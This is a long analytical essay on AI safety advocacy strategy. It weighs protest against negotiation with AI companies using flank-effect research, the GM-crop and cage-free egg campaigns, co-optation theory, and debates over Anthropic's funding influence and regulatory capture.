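Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, built a formal model of such cases. A confrontational activist and a cooperative activist face two firms, one that only maximises profit and one that already regulates itself. A firm can avoid becoming the confrontational activist's target by making an offer to the cooperative one. In an online experiment where people played these roles, the firms offered more when the confrontational activist could do them more harm.

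When a company compares the cost of refusing with the cost of agreeing, it must also consider how likely an agreement is to prevent protest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protest campaign would cost an AI company $50 million. The chance that the protesters go ahead is 80 per cent if the company rejects a moderate group's proposal for outside testing, and 10 per cent if it accepts. Accepting therefore saves the company an average of (0.8 − 0.1) × $50 million = $35 million, so it should agree to a testing programme that costs $30 million.

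Now suppose that the protesters want the company to close, so an agreement on testing would reduce the chance of a campaign from 80 per cent to only 60 per cent. Accepting would save the company (0.8 − 0.6) × 50 = $10 million, which is less than the agreement would cost, so the company refuses. The table shows the most the company would spend on an agreement in each case, and also if a campaign would do twice as much damage.

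| Invented figures | Agreement cuts the chance of a campaign from 80% to 10% | Agreement cuts it from 80% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign would cost $50m | $35m | $10m |
| Campaign would cost $100m | $70m | $20m |

A negotiator would benefit more from weak protesters who would stop after a concession than from strong ones who would not. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that Stop AI's blockades will help METR or the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-level access in October 2026, and five weeks later Stop AI's members blocked the company's front door. METR could not have promised to prevent this, since it has no influence over Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban. Anthropic presumably had other reasons for giving METR access, but doing so did not prevent the blockade. PauseAI's complaint about Google's late safety report was more useful to a negotiator, because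 Google could have ended it by publishing reports on time.

The experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* also found that both activists favoured the self-regulating firm. The confrontational activist threatened it with a milder campaign, and the firm offered less to the cooperative one. A company with a reputation for caution might therefore be able to make smaller concessions. AI activists have only partly followed this pattern. Many people who quit ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, but Guido Reichstadter held his hunger strike outside Anthropic, and the March 2026 marchers went there first.

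Second, donors in the experiment moved money from the cooperative activist to the confrontational one. They had noticed that the cooperative activist benefited from the threat without paying for it. They moved more when the activists cared about both activists' results rather than only their own. Donors to AI safety have done nearly the reverse. PauseAI's global organisation spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, under a fiftieth of the grant that came with Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board. These donors may have missed an opportunity, or they may have reasonably feared that protesters would damage the reputations of groups they already supported, a risk that the experiment's online participants did not face.

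### Officials who can decide and officials who can't

Grandy and Hiatt looked for flank effects in real decisions, using 778 applications to license American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. Environmentalists opposed many of them by filing formal objections or protesting. Regulators eventually approved 88 per cent, so the researchers measured how long approval took, which averaged 1,695 days.

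Across all the applications, the study found no clear effect from combining protests and objections. Where state law gave regulators a lot of freedom to use their own judgement, the combination was associated with a 90 per cent longer wait, or about 1,526 extra days. Where regulators had little freedom, it was associated with a 33 per cent shorter wait, or about 560 fewer days, which favoured the developers.

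Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who gets blamed. An official with discretion is held responsible for the decision, and can calm a public row by giving the moderates some of what they want. An official who must follow detailed rules can blame the politicians who wrote them, and those politicians can dismiss the whole movement as extremists. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not assign protests at random, so activists may have protested most against plants already in difficulty. Only 12 per cent of the licences faced both methods at once, so the result for regulators with little discretion is based on few cases.

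If the pattern holds for AI, protesters should target officials who have a decision to make. The European Commission can refuse to give legal force to a technical standard it considers too weak, so a protest campaign might help a consumer group that is objecting to the same clause in committee. California's officials cannot block a dangerous model under SB 53, and could truthfully tell protesters that the law gives them no choice. Chief executives have wide discretion over their own companies but often talk as if they had none, arguing that a rival or China would carry on without them. The more widely people believe this, the less a protest at a company's office can help anyone negotiating with the company.

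### What people think of the protesters, the cause and the policy

Studies of disruptive protest often seem to contradict one another because they measure different opinions. The same person can dislike a blockade, worry about the problem that prompted it, and oppose the law the protesters want.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six, participants supported a movement less when its members took actions such as blocking motorways or vandalising property. In five, they also supported its central cause less. They thought the actions immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less. The dilemma is that such actions also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. In PsyPost's *New psychology research finds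 extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), the researchers suggest that people who are outraged, or who think change is largely impossible, may act simply to express themselves rather than to win support.

Two of the same researchers then studied how radical groups affect support for moderate ones. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Everyone read about two groups in the same movement. The second group was always the same and held peaceful demonstrations. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either organised marches and teach-ins or blocked offices and poured blood and entrails over meat lorries. The researchers also varied its aims, from better conditions on farms to an end to all use of animals.

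The first group lost a good deal of support by being disruptive, but the peaceful group gained a little. Its average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a longer scale, in a similar experiment about climate groups. Both gains are small, about one-seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). Support for climate policies did not fall.

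The first group's aims made hardly any difference to support for the peaceful group. Activists often say that extreme demands make modest ones look reasonable, an effect they call shifting the Overton window. These experiments suggest that demanding a permanent ban on superintelligence would not, by itself, make compulsory testing more popular. Simpson and colleagues admit that their design encouraged participants to contrast the groups by presenting one straight after the other. In ordinary life, people may hear about a blockade and a petition months apart and remember only that both concerned animals.

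Social Change Lab tested the idea on a real campaign. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, but the COP27 climate conference took place during the same fortnight and could explain the rise. Stronger evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth, though not to climate policies. Here too, the survey asked about both groups, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

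*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found no benefit to other groups from disruptive protest. The study gave 1,698 people in Germany one of three invented news reports about a climate protest. Support for the protesters' actions averaged 8.0 on an 11-point scale when they stood in a park, 5.9 when they blocked the street beside it, and 5.6 when a driver also attacked them. Support for their demands and feelings towards other climate activists were about the same in all three cases. The participants were volunteers who were more left-wing than the average German, and two-thirds were men, but the results were similar among right-wing voters and regular drivers.

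Two further studies found that disruption helped the cause in some respects. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Both groups thought worse of activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint than of activists who held a rally. But reading about the blockade made the British participants more concerned about climate change and more willing to act.

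*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) tested real news articles instead of invented reports. In the study, 2,573 people each read one of 100 British articles about disruptive protests, and a comparison group of 649 read nothing. Those who read an article were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem and less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Their support for environmental policies rose by 3 per cent from 47 per cent. The preliminary write-up does not specify whether this means 3 percentage points (to 50 per cent) or a proportional rise (to about 48 per cent). Because the comparison group read no article, a report about a peaceful march might have had the same effect.

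| Study | Opinion of the disruptive protesters | Opinion of moderate groups | Opinion of the cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues, six experiments | Fell in all six | Not reported | Support for the cause fell in five |
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Fell | Rose slightly | No fall in policy support |
| Social Change Lab, panel survey | Not reported | Rose with awareness of the protesters | No clear link with policy support |
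| Joly and colleagues, experiment | Support for their actions fell | No change | No change in support for their demands |
| Experiments reported by Anthropocene | Fell | Not reported | Concern rose in the one study that asked |
| Vandeweerdt, experiment with real news | Fewer readers called themselves environmentalists | Not reported | Policy support rose slightly |

Disruptive protest nearly always lowers people's opinion of the protesters. Its effect on support for the cause seems to depend on the movement, and studies of climate protest suggest less harm than studies of other movements. Most Europeans had made up their minds about climate change long before the road blockades, so the blockades gave them little reason to change their views.

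Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on AI protest. There are reasons to expect worse results for AI than for climate. Many people say they fear advanced AI but have thought about it only briefly, and they may take their view of the danger from whoever is in the news. They would also struggle to tell the factions apart. Participants in the flank experiments had a clear description of each group, whereas newspaper readers have to distinguish between PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug. On 19 November 2026, a lawful rally and an illegal blockade took place outside the same Anthropic building.

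### How Europe kept out genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe won one of the few modern campaigns to halt a profitable technology across most of a continent. In the early 1990s few Europeans had heard of GM food. The first crops arrived in March 1996, the same month the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people. The following February, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Both pieces of news made people less willing to trust scientists and ministers about food, though neither had much to do with GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

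Campaigners used this mood in several ways at once. Some pulled up crops in test fields or blocked ships. Others, including Friends of the Earth, handed out leaflets outside supermarkets. The British chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large British chains and many food manufacturers had done the same by spring 1999. In June 1999, five governments declared they would block new approvals, and the European Union authorised no new GM crops for several years.

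Supermarkets were the part of the industry most vulnerable to pressure. Monsanto, the leading seed company, would have lost its European business by giving in, but a supermarket could change a few recipes, buy ordinary soya and advertise the change. Once supermarkets refused GM ingredients, governments had less to lose by restricting the crops, because farmers would have had trouble selling them. However, several countries had already banned approved crops in 1997, before the supermarkets acted, and Green parties sat in some of the governments that later blocked new crops.

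It is hard to tell how much the radicals contributed. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Crop destruction made trials more expensive (guarding one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000), but companies also had less reason to test crops they could no longer sell. The activists who destroyed crops stayed on good terms with the mainstream organisations, and there was little public backlash. In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture deflected similar protests by pointing to farmers' associations that wanted the crops, as Grandy and Hiatt note.

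The European campaign against GM food did not stop the technology elsewhere. American farmers were planting more than 70 million hectares of GM crops by 2018, and Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed. This hardly troubled European shoppers who just wanted to avoid eating GM food, but a similar outcome would trouble people who fear superintelligence, because a system trained in another country could kill them just as easily.

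### How campaigners got hens out of cages

American animal advocates combined threats and negotiation more deliberately. Most laying hens in the United States lived in wire cages that gave each bird less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. In 2011 the Humane Society of the United States was collecting signatures for ballot measures against cages in Washington and Oregon. It dropped both measures in return for a deal with the egg industry's main trade body, and the two lobbied Congress together for a law requiring larger cages. Beef and pork producers, who feared similar rules for their own industries, helped to defeat the bill, so the advocates had given up the ballot measures for a law that the egg industry could not deliver.

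They then put more effort into companies that buy eggs. A group such as The Humane League would write privately to a restaurant chain and ask it to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date. If the chain refused, the group publicised footage of caged hens, sent protesters to the chain's restaurants and had supporters phone its offices. The campaign stopped when the chain signed the pledge. In September 2015, McDonald's promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens in the United States and Canada within ten years, and more than a hundred other companies made similar pledges over the next year or so.

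The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 6 per cent in 2015 to about 40 per cent in 2024. State laws contributed to the increase, particularly California's, which applies to all eggs sold in the state wherever the hens live. McDonald's met its American cage-free target early, but the supermarket chain Kroger weakened its own, so advocates had to keep checking companies' progress and sometimes start campaigning again.

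In the bargaining model, these agreements worked because The Humane League controlled both the threat and the offer. A restaurant chain that signed could expect the protests to stop. More radical activists disliked the pledges because they want people to stop eating eggs altogether, but they lacked the staff to keep campaigning against every company that had settled.

The GM and egg campaigns differ from the campaign against frontier AI in ways that mostly make AI harder.

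| | GM crops in Europe | Caged hens in the United States | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign competition | Countries could refuse the crops while others grew them | Buyers could set the same terms for every supplier | A company that stops may lose its lead to a foreign rival, and the danger remains |
| Visible harm | None proven to shoppers, but recent food scandals | Easy to film | Some incidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, but the worst harm lies in the future |
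| Cheap substitutes | Ordinary soya and maize | Cage-free eggs at a modest extra cost | Other chatbots, but nothing that replaces the most capable models |
| Who could give in cheaply | Supermarkets | Restaurants and food companies | Perhaps business customers and town councils |

The GM campaigners won without showing that anyone had fallen ill, which is some evidence that AI safety advocates could win without visible harm. Foreign competition is a more serious obstacle. California can keep out eggs from caged hens by restricting sales, but sales restrictions would not stop an AI company from using a new model in its own research for months before selling it. Safety advocates worry about that use at least as much as about the sale.

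Advocates could still look for organisations that can put pressure on AI companies as supermarkets did on egg producers. A bank or hospital that buys AI models could refuse any model that independent evaluators had not tested, and would lose little if several suppliers met the condition. Town councils that turn down data centres are in a similar position. Neither could bring about a pause, but a demand for testing is much more like a demand for cage-free eggs than a demand to stop is, because both require companies to change how they make a product.

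### Bill Moyer's four roles

Bill Moyer, an American organiser who worked on Martin Luther King's Chicago campaign and later campaigned against nuclear power, argued that a successful movement needs people in four roles. Citizens win the public's trust by appealing to widely shared values. Rebels use protest and civil disobedience to force an issue into public view. Change agents organise ordinary people and build coalitions. Reformers turn the demand into laws and policies. In *Doing Democracy* (2001), Moyer warned that people can play each role badly, for example when rebels turn to violence or reformers settle for too little.

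PauseAI's leaders applied the scheme to AI in 2026. They classed scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as citizens, and ControlAI and MIRI as reformers. They consider PauseAI a change agent, although most people would see a group that organises marches as rebels. They think marches show politicians how many voters care, and they reserve the rebel role for groups that draw on general hostility to AI. They expect the four roles to reinforce one another, ideally with some coordination.

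Moyer based the scheme on long experience, but it is untested, and PauseAI's leaders call it a rule of thumb. All four roles appear in the campaign against GM crops, with Green ministers as reformers and crop destroyers as rebels, but they probably appear in most failed movements too. To test the scheme, someone would have to assign the roles before knowing which movements had won.

AI groups coordinate less than the scheme assumes. PauseAI's British branch has marched with Pull the Plug, and PauseAI's constituent emails could help ControlAI's lobbyists. But PauseAI's leaders expelled people who wanted to chain themselves to doors, Stop AI's members have heckled safety researchers at conferences, and ControlAI's staff attack the field's largest funder. Fournes's opposition to direct action is also hard to reconcile with a theory in which movements need rebels.

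A flank effect can occur without coordination. Grandy and Hiatt searched the press releases and formal objections in their hydropower cases and found no sign that the moderates had organised the protests. Open coordination could do harm, because moderates benefit from the contrast only if people believe they are different from the protesters. But a negotiator who wants to offer a company peace needs some influence over the protesters. The Humane League avoided this conflict by both protesting and negotiating itself, but METR could not expect to keep its access to Anthropic if it organised a march against the company.

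Protesters can help a negotiator without speaking to one if they announce in advance what would make them stop, and keep their word. A company can then weigh that concession against another year of protests. Stop the AI Race has come close to doing this by asking chief executives to promise a conditional pause. But a chief executive who made the promise could not be sure that the protests would stop, because the marchers have at different times also asked for a treaty and a state of emergency in San Francisco.

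## Which side strengthens those already in power

Protesters and negotiators can help each other, but many people on each side think the other is helping the AI companies. The charge against engagement combines four claims:

1. Institutions admit critics in order to look legitimate and give them no real power.
2. Critics who build organisations and negotiate stop causing trouble, which was the source of their power.
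3. They come to depend on the industry for money, data and jobs, so they criticise it less.
4. The rules they help to write favour the companies that already lead.

### The farmers of the Tennessee Valley

*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, is the classic study of how institutions absorb outsiders. The American government created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. The Authority needed local support, so it worked through local institutions. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or decision-making to avert a threat to the organisation.

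Selznick used the term "formal co-optation" for cases where an institution shares the appearance and routine work of authority. The Tennessee Valley Authority did this with county farmers' associations, which helped run fertiliser trials but did not set policy. In informal co-optation, an institution shares actual power with people strong enough to hurt it. The Tennessee Valley Authority let the agricultural colleges run its farm programme, and the colleges and their ally, the American Farm Bureau Federation, defended the Authority in Washington. The programme then favoured prosperous farmers over poor tenants.

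Selznick's study therefore supports only part of the charge. The farmers' associations gained little from being admitted, but the colleges changed the Authority a good deal. Outsiders' power over an institution before they joined seems to matter more than whether they joined. OpenAI could have managed without the grant that put Holden Karnofsky on its board, and he had little visible effect there. The companies that the European Commission consulted on its code of practice could refuse to sign it, and they got their own workshops with its drafters.

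Companies gain respectability from safety work. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), officials and people in the industry have seen Anthropic as the cautious developer since its founding. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that safety work can give exploitative systems "a veneer of safety". Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies also use evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques to influence the law. For example, a regulator who accepts a good test score as proof of safety may never ask whether anyone should sell the product.

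### Whether organising drains a movement

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued against organisation in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They studied American movements of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, and of Black Americans and welfare recipients after the Second World War. They argued that poor people won concessions through disruption, such as factory occupations. Organisers then tried to build permanent associations with members and dues. Officials gave these associations access and money while the disorder lasted, and lost interest once it died down.

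Gamson's data are evidence against this, since the centralised groups he studied did better than the divided ones. The argument also fits AI safety poorly, because the movement had research institutes and lobbyists years before it had marches, so there was little disruption for them to reduce. It better fits Google's staff, who stopped their revolt over Project Maven after winning a written pledge on weapons. When Google dropped the pledge seven years later, they were no longer strong enough to win it back.

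### Money, jobs and the habit of silence

The Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047, now itself argues that AI safety researchers depend on Anthropic. Its November 2026 newsletter, *AISN #86*, describes Anthropic's leaders as "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety. The center thinks researchers avoid criticising the company for fear of losing grants or future jobs.

The claim about funding is exaggerated, because Coefficient Giving is the field's main funder and the Future of Life Institute pays for much of PauseAI's work. But Anthropic's money may soon far exceed both. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One per cent of that would be more than 1,800 times what PauseAI's global organisation spent in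 its first three years.

Anthropic is also committing 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, and the fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political gifts. Anthropic owns the fund outright. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that the company therefore controls the decisions and chooses what to disclose. She adds that nonprofits "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". They may start doing so before any money arrives, and many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

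It is harder to show that dependence keeps people quiet. The Center for AI Safety offers a second explanation for the mild criticism of Anthropic, that most people in the field believe the company is the most responsible developer. People who sincerely believe this would hold back with or without a grant. Nobody appears to have compared how often funded and unfunded groups criticise the company.

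Interview evidence on academic research is similarly ambiguous. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy, and academic capture came up in 10 of 17 interviews. Universities need company money and computing power, which can influence what they study. One ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a conference who had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. But the researcher also described the group as very critical of corporate influence, so their ties had not silenced them.

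METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports while relying on the company for data. Other groups that usually work through institutions have gone further. On 12 November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, which also comments on bills in Congress, and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, calling their conduct "blatantly illegal". Six days later the Center for AI Safety publicly broke with Anthropic.

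### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center released *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, of using "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public, and of weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that benefit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

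In *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI. They include Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said they all recognised the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

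Two of the accusations are well supported. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause unilaterally, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* confirms that Anthropic advertised a "virtuous cycle" in its share filing, in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center's allegation that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York is more open to interpretation. In California, the company asked for changes to SB 1047 and later endorsed the milder SB 53. This may have weakened the rules, but it may also have helped to get a bill signed.

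Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival company xAI, which Hendrycks has advised, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which depends on freely available models. Many others are senior professors who don't need Anthropic's grants, so their signatures are weak evidence of how free its potential grantees feel. The share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. Anthropic may have lost some of its reputation for caution, but there is no published measure of this.

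### Which rules the industry wants

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Critics often use the term more loosely, for any rule that a company likes.

Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that regulatory capture would produce weak AI rules or none. The classic theory is instead that leading firms seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals, and some critics accused Dario Amodei of this over his September essay, according to TheWrap. Only three of the interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought it made no sense to worry about such barriers when a training run costs billions of dollars. The interviews took place in early 2024, when most of the experts did not think American policy was yet captured, and before the industry began spending heavily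 on elections.

More recent work also suggests that the industry mainly wants fewer rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international summits. They found 249 instances of capture. The most common involved claims that regulation stifles innovation, or companies evading existing law. Their count measures what journalists and other writers described, so it can't show how often the tactics worked. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. It puts more weight on the risk that lawyers, doctors and teachers would capture the regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

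The charge that engagement produces rules that favor incumbents is therefore partly right. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. SB 53 partly fits this pattern, since the leading developers already published safety frameworks. But it exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so it hardly keeps out start-ups. Engaged advocates have helped incumbents more where officials could treat a voluntary promise as a substitute for law. Several of the experts feared that Anthropic's scaling policy and the 2023 White House commitments would have this effect.

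### The empty seat

The charge against refusal also has four parts:

1. If critics stay away, the industry writes the rules alone.
2. Outside pressure hurts the companies that listen and spares the others.
3. Warnings about AI's enormous power help companies to sell it.
4. A government could enforce a pause only by taking strong control of computing.

Alex McCoy of Humans First argues in Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that the groups that turn up will shape the result. If the safety community avoids politics, he warns, "its concerns will be left out".

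Critics do bring regulators evidence that they would not get from companies alone. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of proposed rules or requests for information about AI in the United States. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence. Civil society groups, universities and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. If these groups all stayed away, officials would see a narrower range of evidence.

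Officials can read a public comment and change nothing. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to defend their rules in court, and they often cite ones they reject. A critic's careful comment may then mainly help the agency show that it listened.

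A seat on a committee can give a critic equally little influence. If twenty members decide by majority, one critic changes the result only when the others are almost evenly split. If they decide by consensus, the critic can at least delay a decision, as experts on Europe's AI standards committee did over the definition of risk. Civil society holds few of that committee's seats, however.

Most people who refuse to join one institution also take part elsewhere. Access Now, for example, left the Partnership on AI but kept campaigning for a ban on biometric surveillance. The argument that staying away strengthens those already in power is strongest against people who boycott legislatures and regulators, which will make binding rules with or without them. It is weak against someone who declines a place on a company's ethics board, because the company can ignore the board.

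### Whether pressure punishes the careful companies

Scott Alexander has argued that shaming AI companies mostly hurts those capable of shame. The MisAnthropic signatories singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company", although they said its rivals were racing too. PauseAI likewise protested against Google over a promise Google had made. A company that makes no promises can't be accused of breaking them, so executives may learn from such campaigns to promise less.

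So far there is little sign that protest has caused a careful company to fall behind a reckless one. Anthropic has faced a hunger strike, marches and a blockade since September 2025, and was still leading the AI race a year later. Activists can also avoid rewarding companies that stay silent by pressing every company for the same commitment, as Stop the AI Race did when it marched on xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. A lawsuit against all five major developers does not depend on any of them acting out of conscience.

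### Warnings as advertising

People in the AI ethics camp often complain that talk of extinction flatters the industry. An investor who hears that a product could overpower humanity may conclude that it is very valuable. Anthropic's share filing gives this complaint some support, because its leaders call a process dangerous and the filing presents the same process as a commercial advantage. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who signed the statement against Anthropic, accused its leaders of publicly warning about uncontrollable systems while boasting to investors.

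The researcher who resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay wrote, in posts quoted by TheWrap, that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sounded moderate in the press expressed fear in private. He may be right that they are sincere, but sincere warnings can still help sell shares.

The industry's political spending is better evidence. Leading the Future's donors funded a campaign for light regulation, which would be a strange use of money if they benefited from fear of AI. Most American voters now expect AI to do more harm than good, and many have voted for limits on data centres. Warnings may help a company raise capital and hire staff, but they also make voters want to restrain it. A protester's warning promotes the company less than a chief executive's does, because it comes with a demand to stop.

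### Who would enforce a pause

A frontier training run is hard to hide, since it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. To enforce a pause, a government would need to know who owned the chips, inspect data centres and punish anyone who trained a forbidden model. As researchers find more efficient methods, the same result takes fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty that would have restricted some kinds of research and required monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a number that a university laboratory might own.

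Governments can abuse their power over AI companies. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two disagreed over contract terms. The National reports that Anthropic was still fighting the administration in court in November. The government's threat would have been even stronger if officials could also have switched off the company's computers.

Supporters of a pause answer that the alternative concentrates power too. If a few companies build superintelligence, they may control it, they may lose control of it, or a government may seize it. Legislators could limit the state's powers with court review, an expiry date and international inspectors. They would also have to forbid governments from training such models, because a pause that exempted the military would only hand the technology to the state.

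This is an argument against strong enforcement rather than against protest or refusal. ControlAI does not march, but its British bill would need this kind of monitoring too. Researchers can resign and customers can cancel subscriptions without any new state power.

### Whether AI safety seeks power for itself

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, called the AI safety movement "structurally power-seeking" in a 2024 essay. He meant that its strategies work by gaining money, government posts and influence over AI companies, whatever its members intend, and that other people naturally defend themselves against this. He told interviewers the same year that the movement had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals and too little into its public image. In a remark quoted by Transformer, he said outsiders find it hard to trust the movement's stated motives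 when these "tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". He wanted advocates to put more weight on being open and trusted.

Ngo's criticism can hold even if everyone involved is sincere. Anthropic's founders may have meant to make AI safer, and they now hold a majority of votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The criticism applies less to advocates who want someone else to hold the power. For example, SB 1047 would have given powers to California's attorney general, and a citizens' assembly would give them to people drawn from the public. Readers can therefore ask who would hold the new power under any proposal, and who could take it away.

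Ngo's complaint also applies to protest groups. They operate in public, which answers part of it, but nobody elected them either, and Pull the Plug won't name its main donor.

### People whom AI already harms

Another common criticism is that AI safety neglects people whom AI already harms. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

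The definitions produce some of this gap. Silva defined ethics research as work on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so such papers would naturally mention those harms more often. The models also had only titles and abstracts as input. But the definitions can't explain the growth of safety research, and they closely match what companies count as severe risks. Most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it.

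Researchers in the two fields also rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. These figures show that the fields are separate, but not that safety research takes money or attention away from ethics, which critics call the distraction argument. Testing that argument would require knowing what the same funders and legislators would otherwise have done. The weaker treatment of discrimination in Europe's code of practice gives the critics some support.

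Protest movements can also neglect the people most affected by AI. The marchers outside Anthropic in March 2026 were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer, which lists women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi among those missing from the movement. McCoy thinks organisers should put the people most affected at the centre because they will fight the hardest.

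### The four tests applied

The table compares what each approach has done to decision rights, information, money and legitimacy.

| | Engagement | Protest and refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Small gain for outsiders. Companies must publish safety plans and follow them, but no American law lets officials block a dangerous model. | Gain for outsiders over land and power supplies. Companies still decide what to train and release. |
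| Information | Clear gain for outsiders. Evaluators see internal data and publish their conclusions, though companies can remove much of the evidence. | Mixed. People who resign have exposed secret terms and private fears, but lose access afterwards. |
| Money | Probably a gain for companies. Safety work improves products, and donations linked to Anthropic may come to dominate the field. | Mixed. Cancelled data centres cost developers money, but the main boycott sent customers to a rival. |
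| Legitimacy | Gain for companies while their partners endorse them, and a loss when those partners contradict them. | Probably a loss for companies, except when threats or violence let them pose as victims. |

Town councils and voters are the only outsiders in the table who could tell a developer not to go ahead. They had that power over land before most of them had heard of AI safety, and they have used it mainly to protect their water, keep electricity bills down and limit noise.
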